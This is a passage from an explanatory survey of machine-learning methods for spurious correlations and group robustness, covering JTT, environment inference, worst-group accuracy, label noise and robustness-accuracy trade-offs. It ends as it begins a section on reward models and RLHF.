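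Removing those extra photographs from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the conflicting groups, worst-group accuracy was just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. In CelebA, the conflicting groups include the largest group, women without blond hair. Replacing each photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference. JTT therefore seems to work by roughly balancing both groups and labels, rather than by finding particular photographs.

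Keeping the error set fixed also helps. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 passes and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. DRO without group labels reselects its high-loss examples at every step, which may be one reason it does worse than JTT on these datasets.

### Groups from invariance or similarity

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes EIIL, a method that uses an ERM model to construct environments. As *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains, the experiments use two environments and give each training example a probability of belonging to each. EIIL adjusts these probabilities to make the split violate the invariance condition as strongly as possible. IRM or a similar method then trains a model on the resulting environments.

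If an ERM bird model relies on the background, an extreme split puts the 950 matching photographs in one environment and the 50 conflicting ones in the other. The background then always predicts the correct label in the first environment and the wrong label in the second, so invariance training discourages its use. Like JTT, the method backfires if the ERM model relies on the bird's shape, because the split then makes the relationship between shape and label appear to change across environments.

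*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the internal features of a trained network, treats the clusters as groups and runs group DRO on them. Because GEORGE doesn't rely on the network's mistakes, it can find a group that the network classifies correctly, as long as the group's examples lie close together in the feature space. It raised worst-group accuracy by up to 22 points over ERM. On CelebA it remained well below group DRO with true labels, but it nearly matched that result when the clusters came from the features of a different, pretrained network.

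Clustering can also split the examples by the wrong feature. If it separated blurred birds from sharp ones, the shape rule's errors would be concentrated in the blurred cluster, while the background rule would be wrong 5% of the time in both clusters. Group DRO would then select the background rule.

### Why the pooled data are not enough

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can reliably find the invariant feature from inputs and labels alone. The paper's example has two cues, which correspond to the digit and its colour in a version of Colored MNIST. The same data could have come from either of two processes, each with two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each cue points to the right label in the first environment, then the second.

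| | Digit | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% |
| Process B | 80% / 70% | 85% / 85% |

The digit is invariant under process A, and the colour is invariant under process B. In the pooled data, the digit is right 75% of the time and the colour 85% under both processes. Each combination of digit, colour and label is also equally common under the two processes. For example, both cues are right for 63.75% of the examples under either one. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must treat the two cases alike, so it will choose the wrong cue in one of them. IRM can tell them apart if it has the environment labels.

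To test this, Lin and colleagues trained models on data from each process and evaluated them on data where the spurious cue was right only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Process A (digit invariant) | Process B (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL without environment labels | 67.2 | 17.8 |

ERM relies mainly on colour in both cases because colour is the more reliable cue. EIIL then rejects colour, which is right for process A but disastrous for process B.

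The theorem extends the example. For any pooled distribution of this kind, some other process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, where "invariant" means the direct causes of the label. A method that works without group or environment labels must therefore be relying on a further assumption:

- JTT and EIIL assume that the ERM model relies heavily on the spurious feature. This is plausible when that feature is simpler or more reliable than the core feature. It would fail for birds whose shape was right 97% of the time, if ERM found the best rule.
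- GEORGE assumes that the groups that matter form separate clusters in the network's features.
- Lin and colleagues' own method assumes that some additional variable, such as the date or location of each photograph, tracks the changes in the spurious correlation.

Lin and colleagues' method learns to assign examples to environments using only this additional variable. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the invariance penalty, while the model is trained to minimize it. The assignment cannot depend directly on the model's mistakes, so it cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They give conditions on the variable that are sufficient and, in a fairly general setting, necessary for finding the invariant features. A designer with GPS coordinates for the bird photographs could use them as this variable if the link between birds and backgrounds varied by region.

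The theorem does not rule out JTT as Liu and colleagues used it, because they also had a small validation set with group labels. Such a set can reveal that the final model has dropped the wrong cue.

### The labels used to choose a model

Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings, including T, λ and the learning rate, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In a September 2026 comparison, Luo and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with validation labels and 40.6% without.

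Both figures come from Liu and colleagues. The 81.1% is their main result. Luo and colleagues attribute the 40.6% to *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), which lists it in a table as a result without group labels. It matches the figure Liu and colleagues had published for JTT with settings chosen by average validation accuracy, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from how they chose the settings. On Waterbirds, choosing by average accuracy lowered the worst-group figure from 86.7% to 62.5%.

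The average accuracies in the later tables are less reliable. Both tables give 88.0% for JTT with and without validation labels, but in Liu and colleagues' paper that figure is for the model chosen for worst-group accuracy. The model chosen without those labels probably had a higher average, since it was chosen for average accuracy. The *MaskTune* table also lists ERM's 47.2% as a result without group labels, but that number matches Liu and colleagues' ERM result, for which they also used a labelled validation set.

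Average accuracy is a poor guide here because only 182 of the 19,867 photographs in CelebA's validation set show blond men. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on parameter size. Both make it easier for a network to fit its training data and cancel the effect of the example weights.

JTT doesn't need many validation labels. With a twentieth of the CelebA validation set, which would contain about nine blond men, it still reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds it reached 86.9% with a tenth of the set, or 119 photographs, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. The harder requirement is that someone must know which feature to label, and newer methods often share it. Wang and colleagues, for example, train the network in ProME without group labels, but use group-labelled validation data to fit its last layer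 and select the final model.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use no group labels. They train a network with ERM, use a heat map to find the parts of each image that most influenced its prediction, cover those parts and train for one more pass. This reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on CelebA. The method assumes that the cue the network relies on most occupies a limited area of the image and that covering it leaves enough of the core feature visible. Their Waterbirds result, 86.4%, is harder to compare with others because they first corrected the dataset, removing images with more than one bird and fixing wrong labels. ERM alone reached 80.8% on the corrected version. Luo and colleagues' table places the 86.4% beside an ERM figure of 73.2%, which makes the improvement look like 13.2 points instead of 5.6.

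Luo and colleagues also work without group labels, and decide which images to generate by clustering the features of a pretrained image model. On Waterbirds, they refitted an ordinary network's last layer on a balanced set of these images. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 84.1% to 88.6%, depending on how many images they generated, compared with 89.7% for a balanced set of real images. In this comparison, they give no rule for choosing the number of generated images without group labels.

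### Mislabelled examples in the error set

Wrong labels contaminate JTT's error set, much as they distort DRO without group labels. Suppose the identification model classifies by background alone and annotators mislabel 10% of the 1,000 bird photographs at random. Of the 950 photographs where bird and background match, 95 are mislabelled and enter the error set. Of the 50 where they conflict, 45 are correctly labelled and enter it too, while the 5 mislabelled ones appear to match and are left out. About two thirds of the 140 photographs in the error set are therefore mislabelled.

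Upweighting these photographs can ruin the final model. At λ = 19, which balanced the groups when the labels were clean, the shape agrees with the label only 49% of the time. Predicting the opposite of the background is right 76% of the time, so training now favours this new spurious rule.

Labelling mistakes concentrated in a small group cause a different problem. If annotators mislabel 10 of the 25 waterbirds over land as landbirds, only 1% of all labels are wrong. But a model that relies on the background will also classify those ten photographs as landbirds, so the error set will leave out 40% of the group.

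Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, calculate weights without using a model's mistakes. They start from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and build a reference distribution that gives extra weight to the conflicting groups. They then use optimal transport to move the weight of the training examples onto reference examples with the same label. The transport minimises the squared distance between the examples' features in a pretrained network, averaged over all the weight moved.

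The solution gives each training example a number fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. If all examples start with equal weight, the new weight of example i is proportional to

exp(−fᵢ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. The final model needs only one run of ERM with these weights.

An annotator might mislabel a photograph of a duck on a lake as "landbird". The algorithm can then match it only with landbirds in the reference set. If the pretrained features capture the bird as well as the lake, the duck is far from all of these landbirds and gets a low weight, while a real landbird in front of a lake is close to some of them and gets a higher weight. But if the features mainly capture the lake, the two photographs have similar features and the method cannot separate them.

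Jo and colleagues report that their method substantially outperforms earlier ones when labels are wrong, including when the mistakes are concentrated in small groups. They find that an earlier remedy, which corrects labels by looking at similar examples, degrades substantially when the mistakes are concentrated this way. Their method handles label noise in the training set by relying on a noise-free validation set, so someone still has to identify the groups.

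### Very small groups

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested how well inferred groups can replace true ones when conflicting examples are very scarce. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heat map for each image showing which parts influenced the network, then clusters the heat maps to reveal different decision strategies. A person can then assign group labels to whole clusters.

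In one comparison of methods, SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. This is a serious limitation because the small groups that are hardest to find are also the ones that most need protection. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method and the only one tested that needs no group labels. Inferring better training groups would not by itself have solved model selection, because conflicting examples were as scarce in the validation data as in the training data.

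*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) describes a neural classification tree that keeps the inferred groups as part of the model. The tree starts with one output for each label. After a round of training, each label splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then trains to predict the branch as well as the label, and the process can repeat. For a new photograph, the highest-scoring output gives both the predicted label and a guess at the group.

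The paper includes a formula for how well mistakes identify conflicting examples. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and let ε be the probability that the network's prediction departs from the spurious feature. If ε is the same in every group, the share of conflicting examples among the mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%. It falls to 32% if ε rises to 0.10, so the method depends on the first-round model following the spurious feature very closely. The 72% figure is meant to resemble Waterbirds, but Liu and colleagues' published proportions imply that conflicting photographs made up less than half of JTT's error set there. Their identification model made far more mistakes on waterbirds on water than on landbirds on land, and the formula assumes that this does not happen.

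The tree's hard branches still contained many of the right examples, including 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. On a set of skin-lesion images in which many benign cases show a coloured patch, they contained only 47% of the benign cases without one. The algorithm chooses the tree's depth by checking accuracy on the groups it inferred, so this step needs no group labels. A designer can inspect the branches to see what the hard examples have in common. An error set also allows this during training, but not for new inputs.

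### Asking a language model for likely shortcuts

In text, a language model can propose shortcuts that people can read and test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show training examples without their labels to a language model and ask for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal includes a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The method then goes through four stages:

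1. Run the code on the training set and keep patterns with a statistically significant link to a label, provided that the link also appears in a separate part of the data.
2. Look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. Keep the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
3. Have a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and have another language model check the result. Keep the pattern if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.
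4. Use each remaining pattern, combined with the labels, to define groups, and refit the classifier's last layer on balanced data.

Stages 2 and 3 distinguish correlations that the classifier uses from those that are only present in the data. For instance, "never" is linked to contradiction in MultiNLI, but a given model may not rely on the word. Of ten patterns tested on MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training procedure, relied on six. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction patterns that BERT used. On sentiment classification, the tests found no patterns that the models relied on, and refitting with the rejected patterns did not help.

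Refitting raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts in natural language inference. On CivilComments, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as refitting with hand-labelled demographic groups. These experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards.

UNMASK avoids the impossibility result by using the language model's prior knowledge of the task. Rewriting a text can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but UNMASK relies on the language model to identify which patterns are unnecessary. If the language model proposes a legitimate cue as unnecessary, the later stages may confirm that the classifier uses it and then train the classifier to rely on it less. An optional filter is meant to prevent this by removing from the list of proposed patterns any that occur in a very large share of a label's examples, on the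 assumption that they are part of what the label means. In the bird photographs, such a filter could remove the water background from the list, because it appears behind 95% of the waterbirds.

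## What robustness costs in accuracy and generalisation

On CelebA, group DRO with early stopping more than doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by three points. A drop like this can have several causes. The model may have stopped using a feature that carried real information about the label. Training may have relied on so few examples that its estimates became noisy. Or the constraint may have moved errors from some groups to others. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

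### Giving up a feature that predicts

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no amount of data removes the loss of accuracy from robustness. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

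With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features and hardly needs x₁.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, cannot change the sign of x₁ but can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the weak features' average is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary.

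A cleverer combination of the features does not help. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In ordinary data, x₁ is wrong whenever it contradicts them. Under attack, x₁ contradicts them 95% of the time and is right every time it does. The inputs look the same in both situations, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. Let β be the probability that it sides with x₁ when the two contradict each other, and α the probability that it rejects an answer both support. Then

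ordinary error = pα + (1 − p)β,

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)α + pβ.

If the ordinary error is at most δ, the accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each cell gives a network's percentage accuracy on unaltered test images, then on attacked ones.

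| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary training | Half unaltered, half attacked images | Attacked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | 92.2 / 1.0 | 90.1 / 69.1 | 89.6 / 69.9 |
| 4 of 255 levels | 92.2 / 0.1 | 88.3 / 55.6 | 86.5 / 57.8 |
| 8 of 255 levels | 92.2 / 0.0 | 84.7 / 37.6 | 79.6 / 41.9 |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. At 4 levels, training on attacked images raised the natural error from 7.8% to 13.5% and cut the boundary error from about 92% to about 29%. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on how likely an attack is.

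### Patterns that people cannot see

Real photographs also contain features like the weak ones in the artificial problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst small change to the input. They set out to show that ordinary networks learn many features that are useful but not robust.

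"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose a new class for each training image, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog still looks like a dog but carries the label "cat". The researchers then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

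When the new classes were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. When each class was relabelled as a fixed other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the network still classified 43.7% correctly. The second result is stronger evidence that the network learned from information that isn't visible, because a little visible information can leak into the random version, but in the fixed version it would have lowered the score.

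These patterns don't fit neatly into the definitions of "spurious". They are stable, since they carry over to new images from the same source, but they fail the causal test, because erasing them does not change what the picture shows. Whether the designer minds them depends on the use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, treats them as real predictors that people miss, perhaps because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns spread across the whole image. A constraint that removes them makes the network's reasons easier for people to follow, but loses the accuracy they provided on new images.

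### Whether the conflict is inherent

The bound of Tsipras and colleagues depends on the robust feature, x₁, disagreeing with the label 5% of the time. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier could be perfectly accurate with or without the adversary. Ordinary photographs may be closer to that case.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. After they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the gap between classes was more than twice the size of the attack in all four datasets.

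If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r stays closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the closest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The artificial problem has no such gap, because its normal distributions overlap.

The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The separation it requires is easy to satisfy, because two photographs of different things nearly always differ sharply at some pixel. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. The robust networks they examined did far better on training data than on test data. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for this gap, narrowed it for two of the three methods and improved accuracy both with and without an attack.

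Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data. They note that people classify slightly altered images correctly, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists. They then show that adding training examples can make a model less accurate even when the examples are correctly labelled.

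Suppose y depends on z₁ with a coefficient of 1 and does not depend on z₂. The training data don't constrain either coefficient, so a model that fits them with the smallest coefficients sets both to 0. Add one correctly labelled example with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and y = 1. The smallest coefficients that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, which improves the estimate for z₁ but makes the one for z₂ worse. If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated in new data, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

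Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large number of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains on these and the original images, with attacks included. The second model stays close to the ordinary one on typical images while learning to resist attacks. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this removes the drop in accuracy entirely. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of up to 8 levels, it removed part of the drop.

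| | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The robust network is still 4.6 points less accurate than a standard network trained on the same extra images. By contrast, robustness to rotations and small shifts of the image did not reduce accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts from 0.2% to 73.9%.

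Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy when examples were few but began to reduce it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They cite a concurrent theoretical study by Min and colleagues that could reconcile the two results. In that study, the loss of accuracy from resisting weak attacks first rises with the amount of data and then falls, while the loss from resisting attacks strong enough to change the true answer never disappears.

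### Small groups give noisy estimates

A constraint can also reduce accuracy by making training depend on very few examples. Waterbirds has 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. If a model's true error rate on such photographs is 10%, the rate measured on 56 of them has a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 56) = 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. A measured rate anywhere from 2% to 18% would be unsurprising.

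The table applies the same formula to other datasets. The group sizes come from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 methods on 12 datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and NICO++ contains photographs of objects in different settings.

| | Training examples | Smallest group | Standard error at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 4.0 points |
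| CheXpert | 167,093 | 506 | 1.3 points |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 1,003 | 0.9 points |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 0.8 points |
| NICO++ | 62,657 | 0 | no estimate |

Giving small groups more weight makes the whole objective noisier. For a model with a 10% error rate in every group of the 1,000 bird photographs, the ordinary average error has a standard error of 0.9 points. Weighting the four groups equally raises this to 2.2 points, the same as for a plain average over 190 photographs. If training puts all the weight on one conflicting group, it fits only 25 photographs.

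Taking the worst group's measured error rate biases the estimate upward. Both conflicting groups have a true error rate of 10%, but each measured rate has a standard error of 6 points, so the higher of the two will average about 13%. Training then concentrates on whichever group has the harder photographs by chance.

The problem is worse when a designer uses a small group to choose between models. Suppose 50 combinations of settings all produce models that are right on 90% of the smallest group, and the validation set has 56 photographs from it. If the models made their mistakes independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got no more than one photograph wrong and so appeared to be at least 98% accurate. Real models tend to fail on the same photographs, which makes the effect smaller, but a worst-group score is still likely to be too high if it comes from the examples used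 to pick the model.

Model selection matters enough that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* considers a method incomplete without a rule for it. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found that simply choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, the label it predicts least well, works surprisingly well and needs no group labels. Classes are much larger than groups, so worst-class accuracy is less noisy than worst-group accuracy.

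Selecting by worst-class accuracy cannot always work, though. In the bird example, the background rule is right on 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, and the shape rule on 90% of each, so this criterion favours the background rule. Waterbirds and CelebA have both a spurious correlation and one class much smaller than the other, which may be why the criterion does well on them.

### Removing a feature moves errors between groups

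*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when neither of the first two explanations applies. In the paper's theory, the core features determine the label exactly, so the spurious feature adds no information about the label, and removing it leaves the core features intact.

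In one of their examples, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, and therefore s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest coefficients that fit it give z₁ a weight of 2 and the others 0. With s available, it is cheaper to give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Substituting the formula for s shows what that model predicts:

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

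The model that uses s has the right coefficient for z₂, which did not vary in the training data, and the wrong sign for z₃. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. Neither effect can be determined from the link between s and y, and Khani and Liang prove that no condition on that link alone, even perfect balance, guarantees that removing the feature will help.

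They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick. One network also received a label for earrings, the spurious feature, and the other did not. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows results for a version of robust self-training, in which the network without the earrings label also learns from the other network's predictions on 50,000 unlabelled photographs.

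| | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

The one-point fall in average accuracy is the net result of much larger changes in opposite directions. In 1,000 photographs, removing the earring label corrects about 25 answers for people who wear only one of the two items and makes about 35 answers wrong for people who wear both or neither. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy while keeping the gain for the smallest group. Because the photographs still show the earrings, the experiment mainly removes a convenient label, not the feature itself.

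In a test of toxic-comment detection, removing 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "black" lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference across terms in accuracy on harmless comments fell from 20.5 points to 1.8. But accuracy on toxic comments that had contained the word "gay" dropped by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless ones rose by 19. A filter built this way would delete fewer harmless comments but let through more abuse. Some of the 40-point drop may reflect bad labels, since Khani and Liang found that annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

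Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. If the model used both to fit the data, it gives the remaining one a larger weight. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick classifier that also used earrings, accuracy on people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The effect is small, but it would matter to a designer who has labels for the background of each bird photograph and none for the watermark.

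The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarial training produced large differences between classes in both accuracy and robustness.

### Levelling down

The objective in worst-group training depends only on the group with the highest loss, so it gives no weight to how well the model does on the other groups. The method is therefore open to a version of the objection that moral philosophers make to "levelling down", which means making some people worse off and nobody better off in the name of equality.

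Group DRO's objective has the same value for a model with a 10% error rate in all four groups as for one with 10% in one group and 2% in the other three, although the second is plainly better. The objective would also improve if the error rate rose from 2% to 9.9% in three groups and fell from 10% to 9.9% in the fourth. That is not strictly levelling down, since one group gains, but few designers would want it.

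An objective that penalises differences between groups can rank a worse model above a better one. When the variance version of risk extrapolation (REx) is applied to these four error rates, the first model has a sum of 0.40 and no variance, and the second has a sum of 0.16 and a variance of 0.0012. The first model ranks higher once the penalty's weight exceeds 200, even though it gives no group a lower error rate.

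The measured results look more like transfers of accuracy between groups than levelling down. In the lipstick experiment, the worst group gained 26 points. A designer who worries about the remaining cases of levelling down can set a maximum error rate for every group and minimise the average error among the models that meet it. This still protects the worst group and also rewards lower error in the others, though someone has to choose the maximum.

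### Which measure of robustness

Raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures a designer cares about. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for *Change is Hard* and reported a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct).

Suppose 20 men in a set of 1,000 are blond.

| | Blond men found | Other men called blond | Worst-group accuracy | Precision | Average accuracy |
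|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Second model | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% | 16% | 90% |

The second model has far better worst-group accuracy, but five out of six men it calls blond are not blond. If the label were a rare disease, the second model might be the more dangerous one if each positive answer led to an operation, while the first would be more dangerous if it led to a cheap second test.

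Khani and Liang use another measure, robust accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets it right for every value of the spurious feature. On the lipstick task, the network with the earrings label had an average accuracy of 83.5%, a robust accuracy of 66.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. For the network without it, the figures were 82.5%, 82.5% and 59.1%. The first network was one point better on average accuracy but much worse on the other two measures. Robust accuracy suits someone who expects the feature to change arbitrarily, while worst-group accuracy suits someone who must guarantee each group a minimum standard.

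*Change is Hard* also reports that existing methods improve robustness to some kinds of shift but not others. A method that handles a spurious correlation may not help in a setting that never appeared in training, so a single score cannot measure robustness in general.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Despite these possible costs, a large body of evidence suggests that more accurate models tend to be more robust. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on their usual test data and on data from a different source. Models that did better on the usual data also did better on the other data, and the relation was close. It held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across network designs, training lengths and amounts of data. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17,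 a set of tissue images.

Making a model more accurate is not always the best way to make it robust. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that, in several real datasets, improving accuracy on the usual test data brought smaller and smaller gains after the shift and eventually losses. They point out that studies that choose models by ordinary accuracy, a commonly recommended practice, will miss the models that do best after the shift. Such a study may find no trade-off because of how it chose its models.

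Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features are enough to reverse the relation. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using the irrelevant features, which then cause errors on new data. They prove a lower bound on the error after the shift for linear classifiers.

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark does not test for spurious correlations if accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the shifted one rise together. The bird example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a set of models differ only in how often they follow the background instead of the shape when the two disagree. The models that rely more on the background are always more accurate on the training mix. They are also more accurate on new photographs if background and shape disagree in 8% of them, since the background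 rule then scores 92% and the shape rule 90%. If the two disagree in 30%, the background rule scores 70% and the shape rule still scores 90%, so the models with higher training accuracy do worse on the new photographs. On a benchmark where the rate of disagreement always stays below 10%, models that rely more on the background therefore score higher, even though the benchmark is meant to detect that reliance.

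Results on the coloured digits depend on the test in the same way. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods still failed where the link reverses after adding a training environment with a weaker link in the usual direction, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. Averaging over all the test environments would partly hide the failure, and a benchmark without a reversed environment would miss it completely.

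Existing benchmarks may well have this gap. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the makers of NICO++ measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range.

A positive relation could also arise because models differ in general skill. A model that recognises blurred birds better will do better everywhere. Miller and colleagues' models varied widely in skill, which would produce a rising line even if each model lost some accuracy by relying on shortcuts. Their result is therefore good evidence that a stronger model usually copes better with a new source of data, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a designer holds the model fixed and adds a constraint. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the test does break the correlation, the constrained models did better on the worst group and slightly worse on average.

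### When to keep the spurious feature

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, a paper from May 2026, proposes to resolve the conflict by judging models on their accuracy under interventions, where causal features keep working but shortcuts fail. This is a sensible measure when conditions will change. If conditions stay the same, though, the designer still loses accuracy, because a model that stops using the background makes more mistakes on photographs like those it was trained on.

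Even when the mix of photographs stays the same, the choice of rule can depend on how much harm each mistake does. Weighting mistakes by harm has the same effect as copying photographs in JTT. The shape rule is wrong twice as often, but it is the better choice if a mistake on a conflicting photograph does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as any other mistake. That ratio is probably close to 1 for the walkers' app and far higher for the survey of birds outside their usual range.

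The spurious feature is also worth keeping when the core feature is too faint to replace it, or when labelled data are so scarce that the feature supplies information missing from the examples. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the advantage of keeping the feature shrank as the training set grew, which weakens the second reason. With plenty of unlabelled data, self-training gives most of the benefit without relying on the spurious feature. A designer who faces no adversary also has little reason to give up several points of accuracy for robustness to deliberate changes.

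A designer can sometimes avoid the choice. The two bird cues disagree on 140 of the 1,000 photographs. The designer could send those to a person and accept the cues' shared answer on the other 860, which is right for 855 of them. If half of all photographs came to have a misleading background, the cues would disagree on half of them, and the answers accepted without a person would be right only 90% of the time. But the number of photographs sent for checking would more than triple, which the designer would notice without any new labels.

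## Controlling what reward models and language models learn from preferences

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so developers train these models partly on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model to give the chosen responses higher scores than the rejected ones, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

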